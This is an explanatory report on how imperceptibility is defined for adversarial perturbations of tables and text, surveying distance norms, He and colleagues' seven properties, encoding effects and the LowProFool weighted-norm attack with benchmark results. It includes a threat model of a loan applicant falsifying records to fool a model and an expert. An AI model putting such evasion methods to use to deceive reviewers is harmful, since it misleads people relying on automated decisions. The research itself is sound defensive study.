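# Defining imperceptibility for adversarial perturbations of tables and text

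## What an adversarial example is, and why tables and text are different

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The alteration is called a perturbation. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the perturbation is a faint pattern of pixel changes. The model misidentifies the object, but the photograph looks the same to a person. A perturbation is imperceptible if a human observer would not notice it. For photographs, researchers can keep the amount of pixel change small instead of asking an observer, which is a rough but workable substitute. Tables and text have no equally convenient substitute, because changing a cell in a loan application or a word in a film review replaces one visible symbol with another, and anyone comparing the two versions can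 see the change. Researchers have responded with several competing definitions of imperceptibility, which permit quite different perturbations.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition of "adversarial example" in the literature. They chose a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker made it by changing an original. Most work uses the narrower sense given above, in which the attacker starts from an original that the model handles correctly.

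### Attackers and success rates

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and who checks the input. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) outlines one for a bank. A customer applies for a loan, a model recommends refusal, and the customer enters false information to change the recommendation to approval. The application must also remain credible to an expert who may read it. The attack is targeted because the customer wants one particular answer; in an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. Attackers' knowledge ranges from everything about the model, including its internal parameters, to only the answers it returns.

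The usual score for an attack is its success rate. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, their review of 53 studies, define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{misclassified}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

where the denominator is the number of perturbed inputs that the attack produced. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still gets right. The choice of starting inputs matters more than it may seem. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 records and an attack flips 60 of those 90. The success rate is 67%. Someone who also runs the attack on the ten records that the model already had wrong, and leaves them wrong, can report 70%, and ten of those seventy "successes" owe nothing to the attack.

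Ballet and colleagues use a slightly different measure, the share of records for which the perturbation changes the model's output. Their formula does not include the true label, and neither formula has a term for the observer. Imperceptibility affects the score only by limiting which perturbations the attacker may try, so a more permissive definition can make the same model look weaker.

### How imperceptibility became a distance

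Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

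An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. They made AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, label a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

This first formulation sets no upper limit on the perturbation. The authors searched for the smallest one they could find, looked at the results and described them as imperceptible. Later papers, including one by Ballet and colleagues, credit the 2013 paper with a fixed bound that it does not contain. The formulation also depends on an explicit assumption that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". For photographs, then, keeping the perturbation small both hides the change and ensures that the correct label stays the same.

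The fixed bound came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which justified it by the precision of image data. An 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so the paper argued that a model should not respond differently to two images if every pixel differs by less than that. It wrote the condition as $\|\eta\|_\infty < \epsilon$, where $\eta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is small enough for the sensor or file format to discard. In a demonstration on GoogLeNet, another image classifier, an $\epsilon$ of .007, which matched the smallest bit of the encoding, was enough to change the model's answer.

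The same paper uses a much larger bound for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It sets $\epsilon$ to .25, a quarter of the way from white to black, which is a plainly visible change. The paper justifies this bound on the grounds that nearly all pixels in these images are either ink or no ink, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. That is a reason to think the label still holds, but it has no bearing on whether anyone would notice the change. The shift from requiring changes to be invisible to requiring only that people can still read the input therefore began very early, in work on images.

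The form now standard, as Dyrmishi and colleagues give it in their 2025 review, puts the two conditions side by side:

$$\|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^{\text{adv}}) \neq y$$

Here $y$ is the true label of the original $x$. The formula does not require $y$ to be the true label of $x^{\text{adv}}$ too, so $\epsilon$ must be small enough that the perturbation does not change the true label.

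The symbol $\|\cdot\|_p$ stands for a family of distances, the $\ell_p$ norms. For a perturbation with components $v_1, \dots, v_n$,

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

with suitable conventions for 0 and infinity. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described the three in common use:

- $\ell_0$ is the number of values that changed, however large each change was.
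- $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, which can stay small when a great many values change slightly.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change, so every value may move as long as none moves further than the limit.

A perturbation that shifts three pixels by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 has an $\ell_0$ of 3, an $\ell_2$ of 0.3 and an $\ell_\infty$ of 0.2. A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. That change is invisible to the eye and is the smallest the file allows in $\ell_\infty$, but it is about as large as possible in $\ell_0$.

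None of the three norms models human vision. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and they used these because earlier work had. Ballet and colleagues cite a demonstration that a slightly rotated photograph, which looks nearly the same to a person, can be far from the original in $\ell_p$ distance. In the doctoral thesis *Imperceptible adversarial attacks in images*, Dai (2026) calls the definition of imperceptibility an open question even for images and notes that experiments with human subjects have found that $\ell_p$ norms approximate human perception poorly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from two pictures that look identical and a very small $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$. Using these norms is probably tolerable for images, because keeping any of the three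 below a small enough $\epsilon$ does make the change invisible.

### Records, tables of names, and text

This report covers three kinds of symbolic data. The first is the feature record, a row of a dataset with fixed columns, from which a model predicts a label. For example, a model might use the age, income and employment status in a loan application to predict the label "will repay".

An entity table is a table whose cells name people, places or things. *Adversarial Attacks on Tables with Entity Swap* (Koleva, Ringsquandl and Tresp, 2023) studies models that read a column of such a table and assign it types. For example, a model might assign the types Athlete and Person to a column headed "Player" that contains Rafael Nadal. The label belongs to the whole column, not to any single cell. Because a column can have several correct types, the paper counts an attack as successful only if the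 model's answers before and after the attack have no type in common.

Running text is the third kind. A typical task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. Researchers who replace whole words usually measure the perturbation by the number of words changed.

The image definition is hard to apply to tables and text mainly because symbols can't be changed in small steps. There is nearly always another shade of grey between two shades, but there is nothing between "employed" and "unemployed". Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and an attacker can change those numbers slightly. But the result usually corresponds to no word, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of attacks on text. If the attacker changes letters instead, a spelling checker can catch it. Small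 edits can also reverse the correct label, as when someone deletes a "not" from a review, whereas changing a single pixel never turns a cat into another animal.

Numerical columns are a partial exception. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a fraud detector that an attacker might deceive by changing a payment from 100 euros to 101. The change is numerically small, but a reader who sees the two values side by side can still tell them apart.

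Tables also have far fewer values than images. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with one attack, Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, applied to a photograph of a koala and to a medical record used to predict diabetes. The photograph looks unchanged, but the altered numbers in the record are immediately noticeable.

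An argument from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper explains part of this. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the most damaging direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while a table record may have 20. With equal weights, the record would need an $\epsilon$ about 7,500 times as large to move the output as far. Real tabular models presumably give each column much more weight than an image model gives a pixel, which would make the gap smaller, but a record would still need a larger $\epsilon$ because the attacker has fewer values to spread the change across.

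Columns also differ from one another in unit and meaning, so they are not interchangeable in the way pixels are, as Ballet and colleagues point out. A year of age and a euro of income have no common measure, so any distance that adds them up depends on how somebody chose to scale the columns. Columns can also constrain each other. If one holds mortgage debt, another credit card debt and a third the total, changing only one of them produces a record that cannot be true. Photographs rarely have this problem. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) states that images "generally remain valid after slight pixel alterations".

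The type of data also affects who can serve as the "human observer" in the definition. Almost anyone can say what a photograph shows and whether it looks doctored. Ballet and colleagues point out that a row of figures is less readable and calls for expert knowledge, so the observer has to be someone like a loan officer or a doctor. Text is closer to images, since any fluent reader can tell a good review from a bad one. Entity tables probably fall in between, because most people will recognise a column of athletes but fewer will recognise a column of proteins.

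### Three questions for an observer

Asking whether a person would notice a perturbation can mean several things. Gilmer and colleagues, writing mostly about images, distinguished perturbed inputs that a person cannot tell from the original, perturbed inputs that keep the original's content however visible the change is, and inputs that only look real. The corresponding questions for an observer are what differs between two inputs, what label an input should have, and whether somebody has altered it.

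An observer needs the original input only to identify what was changed. In a side-by-side test, the observer sees the original and perturbed inputs together and has to say how they differ. In a single-view test, the observer sees only one input and has to give its label or say whether it was altered.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people, showing them texts both alone and in pairs. Participants first read ten reviews one at a time, five altered and five original in shuffled order, and nobody saw two versions of the same review. They labeled each review positive or negative and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered reviews next to their originals and answered questions about grammar and whether the meaning was preserved. They were not asked to find the changed words at that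 stage, presumably because anyone could do so by comparing the two texts.

For photographs with a very small $\epsilon$, the three questions hardly need separating, because an observer who cannot find a difference will give the same label and suspect nothing. For a loan record, the answers can differ. Suppose an applicant is 41 and employed, with a household income of €36,000, mortgage debt of €20,000, credit card debt of €4,000, total debt of €24,000 and no pets. A competent loan officer would grant the loan. An attacker then changes the employment status to "unemployed". The officer would spot the change immediately by comparing the two records, but would have no cause for suspicion on seeing only the altered one, since unemployed people do apply for loans and the rest of the household may earn the income. The officer would now refuse the loan. The employment example comes from Dyrmishi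 and colleagues' 2025 review, which notes that the change is minimal in $\ell_0$ yet likely to lead to a rightful rejection.

Two other single-cell edits to the same record give other combinations of answers.

| Edit to the record | What differs? | Has somebody altered it? | What is its label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: employed → unemployed | Obvious | No sign of it | Probably "refuse" now |
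| Pets: 0 → 2 | Obvious | No sign of it | Still "grant" |
| Total debt: €24,000 → €19,000 | Obvious | Yes, the debts do not add up | Still "grant" |

All three edits have an $\ell_0$ of 1 and fail a side-by-side test. If the model switches to "refuse" each time, all three also count as successes in the attack success rate, even though the model's new answer in the top row is correct. Only the edit to the number of pets is what most people would call an adversarial example that a loan officer would miss.

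For the answers in the last column, the label is what an officer should conclude from the record. If the label is instead whether the applicant will repay, changing a word on the form doesn't affect it, so the employment edit preserves the label.

### Two meanings of "valid"

Researchers use the word "valid" for two of these properties. In their study of text, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy call an adversarial example valid if people give it the same class label as the original. They treat naturalness, the impression that a person wrote the text and nobody altered it, as a separate property.

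In work on feature records, "valid" is about rules and likelihood. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an object is valid if it respects some natural condition, which the method expresses as constraints on the values of the columns and on the relations between them. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) a valid adversarial record $x^*$ has to satisfy

$$P(X = x^* \mid y) > \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad x^*_i = x_i \text{ for every immutable column } i$$

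In words, the perturbed record must be reasonably probable given the label $y$, and columns that an attacker cannot change in real life, such as a patient's blood type, must keep their values. The first condition doesn't guarantee that $y$ is still the correct label, since the same record can be fairly common both among people who repay and among people who default.

In the loan record, the false total debt keeps the label but breaks a rule, so it is valid in the text sense and invalid in the tabular sense. The change to "unemployed" breaks no rule but probably changes the label, so it is valid in the tabular sense and probably invalid in the text sense. Two plainer terms avoid this confusion. Label preservation means that the perturbed input has the same true label as the original. A feasible record breaks no rule about allowed values or about relations between columns.

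### The rival definitions

Definitions of imperceptibility for symbolic data have multiplied faster than tests of them. In 2024 *Constrained Adaptive Attack* cited three earlier proposals for tables, remarked that nobody had checked any of them against human judgement or compared them with each other, and fell back on the $\ell_2$ norm as the most established choice. The main candidates are these:

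- A perturbation is imperceptible if it is small, either in distance or in the number of values that it changes (the properties that He and colleagues call proximity and sparsity).
- It is imperceptible if it is small after one has weighted each column by how likely an expert is to check it, as Ballet and colleagues propose.
- It is imperceptible if the result is a plausible record, one that obeys the rules of its domain or resembles the rest of the data; *CaFA* (2025) learns many of those rules from the dataset itself.
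- For text, it is imperceptible if the altered version looks the same on the page, or nearly so.
- For text again, it is imperceptible if the wording changes but a reader takes the same meaning from it and finds the result natural.
- For entity tables, it is imperceptible if it has semantic class consistency, meaning that every replacement entity in a column belongs to the same class as the entity it replaces, which is Koleva and colleagues' condition.
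- Against all of these stands the view of Gilmer and colleagues that researchers should first establish whether a realistic attacker needs to hide the change at all.

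## Imperceptible as a small change

Under the definition researchers borrowed from work on images, a perturbation is imperceptible if the altered record stays close to the original. He et al. (2024) observed that attacks on tables commonly use this closeness as their only measure of imperceptibility.

### The case for distance

Distance takes little computation and can be calculated from two rows of numbers without a loan officer's judgment. Two research groups that encode and scale their columns in the same way will get the same figure. An attack needs that figure at every step of its search, which rules out asking a person each time.

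The search can take two forms. An unbounded attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, as Szegedy and colleagues did. A bounded attack fixes a budget $\epsilon$ in advance and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

$$\text{maximise } L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds an approximate solution in one step. It adds either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each column, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. After each step, if a column is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit.

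Ballet and colleagues also argue that $\ell_p$ norms suffer less from such flaws on tables than on images, because a loan application has no counterpart to the slightly rotated photograph, which $\ell_p$ distance places far from the original. For tables, distance may not overstate the size of changes that people overlook, but it can still understate the size of changes that they notice.

Distance also has a justification that doesn't depend on an observer. *CaFA* treats it as a stand-in for the attacker's effort, and its attack limits the largest change to any ordered column while keeping the number of altered columns low. Altering fewer columns presumably takes less effort, just as forging one document is easier than forging five. For purely categorical data, *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) limits only the number of altered columns and calls the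 result "un-noticeable". Its example is genetic data, in which only a few nucleotides mutate.

The definition is probably most convincing for columns that record measurements. A blood pressure of 68 and one of 69 could come from the same patient on the same morning, so a nurse who noticed the difference would have no reason to care. This reasoning is close to Goodfellow and colleagues' original argument about the precision of image files. It doesn't apply to a column such as employment status, where there is no measurement error that could explain a change.

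### Seven properties

He and colleagues agreed that closeness matters but thought it insufficient for tables. They proposed seven properties that an imperceptible perturbation should have, based on earlier papers and on how tables differ from images. Four of the properties have formulas, in which $x$ is the original record and $x^{\text{adv}}$ is the perturbed one.

Proximity is the distance between the two records:

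$$\text{Proximity} = \|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_p$$

He and colleagues allow $p$ to be 1, 2 or infinity, and report results for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.

Sparsity is the number of altered columns, or $\ell_0$:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(x_i^{\text{adv}} \neq x_i)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because a table has few columns, He and colleagues expect an altered column to be more noticeable than an altered pixel. Lower values are better for this metric and the other three.

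Deviation is a Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the columns vary together:

$$\text{Deviation} = \sqrt{(x^{\text{adv}} - x)\, V^{-1} (x^{\text{adv}} - x)^{T}}$$

$V$ is the covariance matrix of the dataset, which contains how much each column varies and how strongly each pair of columns moves together. Suppose income and spending each have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a deviation of about 1.03. Raising income by 1 and lowering spending by 1 gives about 4.47, because few customers in the data earn more and spend less. The $\ell_2$ distance is 1.41 in both cases.

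The formula measures distance from the original record, whereas outlier detection normally measures it from the centre of the data. It therefore captures how unusual the change is, not how unusual the resulting record is. A perturbation that moves a very unusual customer back towards the average can score worse than one that moves an already extreme customer slightly further out. He and colleagues nevertheless treat a high value as a sign that the perturbed record no longer resembles the dataset.

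Sensitivity divides the change in each numerical column by that column's standard deviation:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|x_i^{\text{adv}} - x_i|}{\text{SD}(x_i)}$$

A change of 5 adds 0.5 to the total if the column has a standard deviation of 10, and 2.5 if the standard deviation is 2. He et al. adapted the idea from work on images, where the same amount of noise is easier to see in an even patch of sky than in foliage. The sensitivity values they report are too low to be sums over all columns, and appear to be averages per column.

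The other three properties have no formula, and He and colleagues checked them by examining individual records. Immutability means that the perturbation does not alter columns that cannot or should not change, such as sex or race. Feasibility rules out impossible values, such as an age of 200. Feature interdependency requires related columns to stay consistent, so a new age must match the age group. Other researchers have based entire definitions of imperceptibility on such consistency rules.

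The seven properties matter to different observers. Sparsity matters to someone who can compare the original and altered records and count the changes, while feasibility and interdependency matter to someone who sees only the altered record. None of the seven properties concerns whether the true label is still the same.

### What it costs to change a category

A model can't do arithmetic on the word "employed", so researchers turn categories into numbers first. The usual method, one-hot encoding, gives every category a column of its own, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. If the only options are employed and unemployed, an employed applicant becomes (1, 0) and an unemployed one (0, 1). The distance between them is

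$$\|(0,1) - (1,0)\|_2 = \sqrt{(-1)^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Switching between any two categories in a column counts as a change of the same size, however many categories the column has. Going from full-time to part-time work counts as much as going from full-time work to none. If the numerical columns run from 0 to 1, switching categories is also a larger change than any change to a single numerical column. Moving an applicant's age from the lowest in the dataset to the highest is a change of size 1.

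He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that a tight $\ell_2$ limit all but forbids changes to categories, while a limit loose enough to permit them also permits very large changes to the numbers.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget can rule out such changes completely. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, no entry may move by more than 0.3, so (1, 0) can get no further than (0.7, 0.3). The entry for "employed" is still the larger one, so the record decodes to the same category. The two entries can become equal only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5, so no smaller budget allows a category to change, however many steps the attack takes and however many categories there are.

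This explains a result from He and colleagues, who ran FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.3 and no rule to protect race, sex, marital status or the other categorical columns they considered immutable. Neither attack changed any of those columns in a single record. He and colleagues concluded that the attacks are "incapable" of changing them, and warned against taking this for compliance with the immutability requirement. The encoding and the budget happened to protect the columns, and a budget of 0.6 would remove that protection.

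Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) has no budget, and it left the same columns alone. This is probably because it minimises $\ell_2$ distance, and changing a category moves the record by 1.41 when smaller shifts in the numbers are usually enough. DeepFool, which also has no budget, treats the boundary between the model's two answers as flat and moves the record straight across it. It did change immutable columns. In attacks on the study's neural network, it altered race in 10% of the 6,513 test records from a census dataset, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%.

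An encoding of (0.7, 0.3) describes no possible applicant. *CaFA* requires exactly one entry to be 1 and the rest 0. If researchers pass the fractions to the model, the attack may succeed with a record that nobody could submit. If they round the entries back to (1, 0), that part of the perturbation disappears, and the attack may then fail. How one counts changes also matters. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) counts the encoded columns separately and finds that PGD altered about half of the categorical ones, presumably because any fractional shift counts as a change.

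One-hot encoding also causes a problem for the deviation formula, which uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. The entries for one category column always add up to 1, so each can be calculated from the others, and the matrix has no inverse. Software has to work around this, for example by dropping an entry or using an approximate inverse.

The alternatives to one-hot encoding also have drawbacks. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 makes the distances smaller but imposes an arbitrary order, so "divorced" might be nearer to "single" than to "widowed" only because of its place in the list. He et al. avoided numbering for this reason. They suggest looking into Gower's distance, which usually scores the change in each column between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. A numerical column's score is the change as a fraction of the column's range, while a categorical column scores 0 if unchanged and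 1 if changed. This removes the extra distance that one-hot encoding gives to category changes, although every swap still counts the same.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) uses a cost matrix, which lists a separate cost for every pair of categories in a column, and adds up the costs across columns. A move from full-time to part-time work can then have a lower cost than a move to unemployment. But someone has to fill in the matrix, which greatly weakens the claim that measuring distance requires no human judgement.

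Results also become harder to compare, because a distance measured in one paper has no clear meaning in another that treats the columns differently. Of six earlier papers that *TabAttackBench* lists, one dropped the categorical columns, one numbered the categories, two used one-hot encoding and two binned the numerical columns.

### Five attacks on five datasets

To see how existing attacks score on the seven properties, He and colleagues ran five of them against three models. FGSM and PGD were bounded, while DeepFool, C&W and LowProFool were unbounded. LowProFool is Ballet and colleagues' attack, which favours columns that an expert is unlikely to check. The models were logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier, which both separate two classes with a flat boundary, and a small neural network.

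Three of the five datasets mix numbers and categories: Adult (census records used to predict income), German Credit, and COMPAS (criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending). Breast Cancer and Diabetes contain only numbers, and the researchers ran LowProFool only on these two because it cannot handle categories. They trained the models on 80% of the records in each dataset and used the other 20% to test and attack them.

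All five attacks tested need gradients, which tree-based models don't provide, so the study has no results for trees even though they perform strongly on tables. He and colleagues also excluded two attacks designed to respect the rules of tabular data, one because it had no public code and the other because it needed expert rules that the datasets lack. Four of the five tested attacks come from work on images, so it isn't surprising that they ignore feasibility and interdependency.

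Most of the attacks changed the model's answer on nearly every record. FGSM succeeded on 85.0% of the Adult records against logistic regression, which had classified about 85.3% of them correctly before the attack. Success rates were also close to the models' original accuracy on the other datasets. This is expected if an attack reverses almost all of a model's answers, because with two labels, reversing a wrong answer makes it right. C&W was the exception, with success rates below 30% against the support vector classifier on every dataset. He and colleagues left those combinations out of the comparison.

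The sparsity results were poor throughout. On Breast Cancer, every attack altered an average of between 29.8 and 30 of the 30 columns. On Diabetes, the averages were between 7.4 and 8 of 8. The attacks altered a smaller share of the columns in the mixed datasets, but this mostly reflects how many of those columns are numerical. On COMPAS, for example, they altered about 4 of the 11 columns, and the altered columns were the four numerical ones.

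He and colleagues compare this to the way attacks on images alter every pixel. A simple example shows why it is hard to keep both the distance and the number of changes small. A linear model might add up 30 columns with equal weights, each ranging from 0 to 1, and change its answer when the total rises by 3. Raising every column by 0.1 achieves this at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.55. Raising three columns from 0 to 1 also achieves it, but at a distance of 1.73. An attack that minimises $\ell_2$ will therefore make the thirty small changes rather than the three large ones.

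For logistic regression on Breast Cancer, the average results were as follows. FGSM and PGD had identical scores.

| Attack | Success rate | Columns altered (of 30) | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 96.9% | 29.97 | 1.53 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.99 |
| C&W | 90.6% | 29.81 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| DeepFool | 98.4% | 29.97 | 1.70 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.86 |
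| LowProFool | 98.4% | 29.97 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

C&W has the best score on every imperceptibility metric here and the lowest success rate. He and colleagues found C&W the least perceptible attack overall on logistic regression and the neural network, and concluded that unbounded attacks are generally less perceptible than bounded ones. There are clear exceptions to the second finding. For example, against the neural network on Adult, DeepFool, which is unbounded, scored worse than FGSM, which is bounded, on all four properties, with an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.96 compared with 0.57.

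They also report a trade-off between success and imperceptibility, because successful perturbations from unbounded attacks tended to be larger than unsuccessful ones. This difference may come partly from how they count success. If DeepFool reverses nearly every prediction, its "failures" are mostly records that the model misclassified before the attack. Such records tend to lie near the model's decision boundary, where a small perturbation can reverse the prediction.

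### An 18-year-old over 45

The best-known weakness of these attacks is that they ignore how columns relate to each other. For example, case 285 in the COMPAS data is an 80-year-old white man with no prior offences and a length of stay of 0. His age group is "Greater than 45", and logistic regression correctly rated his risk of reoffending as "Medium-Low". DeepFool changed his age to 18, his prior offences to 38, his length of stay to 799 and his race from Caucasian to Native American. The model then rated him "High", but DeepFool had left his sex and age group unchanged, so the record described an 18-year-old in the age group "Greater than 45".

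He and colleagues contrast this with case 501, an 83-year-old Hispanic man. DeepFool gave him the same new age, number of offences and length of stay, and changed his race to African-American. This time it also changed the age group to "Less than 25", which matches the new age. They attribute the match to coincidence, because DeepFool has no mechanism for keeping columns consistent.

In the printed columns for case 501, proximity and sparsity favour the wrong record. The consistent age group required one more change of category, which adds 2 to the squared $\ell_2$ distance and 1 to the number of altered columns, so the record that contradicts itself counts as the smaller change.

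Neither case is typical. DeepFool changed race in only 8 of roughly 1,400 COMPAS records when it attacked this model. Both cases also end with the same three numbers, which suggests that the software stopped the values at the edge of each column's range. If so, the changes to offences, length of stay and race alone give an $\ell_2$ distance of 2, compared with an average of 0.41 for DeepFool on this model. Even a loose limit on distance would have ruled out both records.

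A limit on distance would not prevent the contradiction, though. Changing an age from 46 to 44 while leaving the age group at "Greater than 45" is a very small change, but it produces the same kind of impossible record. It is also doubtful that "High" is the wrong answer for an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences. The same doubt applies to the paper's diabetes cases, in which attacks raise patients' glucose readings.

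### Numbers without observers

He and colleagues did not test their metrics on human observers. People presumably notice large changes more than small ones and many changes more than few, but the study has no data on how strong either effect is. For example, it does not show whether a doctor would miss a deviation of 0.2, or whether she would be more likely to miss thirty changes of 0.1 than three changes of 1.

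Ballet and colleagues had already conceded part of this in 2019, when they wrote that norms let researchers compare methods but do not show how significant a perturbation is for a given dataset. They therefore compared each perturbation with the distance between the record and its nearest neighbour. On three of their four credit datasets, the perturbations were on average 60% smaller than that distance, so the altered customer was closer to the original than the most similar real customer was. On the fourth, Australian Credit, the perturbations were larger than the distance to the nearest neighbour. The comparison gives the perturbation a scale, but it still involves no observer, and the scale depends on the size of the dataset because neighbours get closer as records are added.

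Defenders of distance metrics can reply that a proxy for imperceptibility only needs to rank attacks correctly. A researcher can tell which of two attacks is more discreet without knowing when a loan officer would become suspicious, as long as the attack with the lower score is also the one people notice less.

This defence is fair where the metrics give the same ranking, as they do in putting C&W first on Breast Cancer. They rank the rest of the table differently. LowProFool beats FGSM on $\ell_2$, deviation and sensitivity but loses on $\ell_\infty$, while DeepFool beats FGSM on sensitivity but loses on the other three. Without human data, no one can tell which order is right. *TabAttackBench* later combined the four metrics into a single score with equal weights, which produces one order by assuming that all four matter equally.

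The reply also doesn't help with bounded attacks, because a budget sets a threshold rather than ranking perturbations. A researcher who claims that a model withstands imperceptible perturbations up to $\epsilon = 0.3$ has to believe that people overlook changes of that size. In a column of ages from 18 to 90, scaled to run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attack make an applicant 21 years older.

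## Imperceptible to an expert who checks only some columns

Ballet and colleagues argued in 2019 that an expert who reads a loan application concentrates on the few columns that matter for the decision, and is also more likely to check that those are true. An attacker should therefore avoid those columns and change ones that influence the model but don't interest the expert. On this view, a large change in an unimportant column, such as the applicant's number of pets, can be less perceptible than a small change in an important one, such as salary. They therefore rejected unweighted distance, which treats equally large changes in the two columns as equally easy to notice.

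### The weighted norm

Suppose the model $f$ gives a record $x$ one label and the attacker wants another, $t$. The attacker looks for the least perceptible perturbation $r$ that produces it:

$$\text{minimise } d_v(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = t \neq f(x), \quad x + r \in A$$

The perceptibility $d_v$ is a norm in which each column has a positive weight $v_j$, representing how likely the expert is to investigate that column:

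$$d_v(r) = \|r \odot v\|_p^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each column's change by that column's weight. Squaring does not affect which of two perturbations scores lower, so the example below leaves out the square.

If salary has a weight of 0.9 and number of pets has a weight of 0.1, with both columns scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 in salary has a perceptibility score of 0.18. A change of 0.6 in pets is three times as large but scores only 0.06.

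Whether the attacker can use this depends on the model. If the model responds three times as strongly to salary as to pets, the two changes move its output equally far, and the attacker should choose pets. If it responds nine times as strongly, matching the expert's weights, the attacker would need to change pets by 1.8 to have the same effect as changing salary by 0.2. Both changes would score 0.18, but a change of 1.8 is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. Ballet and colleagues believe that these adversarial examples exist because the importance of each column to the model differs from its importance to the expert.

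The set $A$ contains the "valid, coherent" records, whose values make sense for their columns. In the experiments, each value only had to stay between the lowest and highest in the dataset. That rules out a negative age but permits a fractional number of pets, or a total debt that does not match its parts. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, object that the method cannot guarantee a feasible record. They treat importance weights as a special case of a more general cost of changing each column.

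The weighting helps preserve the label as well as conceal the attack, an advantage the paper doesn't emphasise. If the columns on which an expert bases her decision stay almost the same, her decision should stay the same too. But this creates a problem for the attacker, because an applicant who deserved a refusal still has the low salary that justified it, and the officer sees that salary next to a recommendation to approve. She may not suspect tampering, but she has good reason to think the model is wrong. The attack therefore works best on an officer who checks the important columns and then leaves the decision to the model.

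### Tests on four credit datasets

LowProFool, short for "low profile", starts from no perturbation and takes a fixed number of steps, each of which tries to lower

$$g(r) = L(x+r,\, t) + \lambda \|v \odot r\|_p$$

$L$ is the loss measured against the attacker's preferred answer $t$, so the attack reduces it. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing heavily weighted columns. LowProFool keeps the version with the lowest weighted norm among those that change the model's answer.

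Ballet and colleagues trained a neural network on each of four credit datasets and attacked 250 test records from each. They mainly compared LowProFool with DeepFool, which minimises ordinary $\ell_2$ distance. In the table, LowProFool's figure comes first in each pair.

| Dataset | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ | Mean weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
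| Default Credit Card | 86% / 100% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% / 100% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

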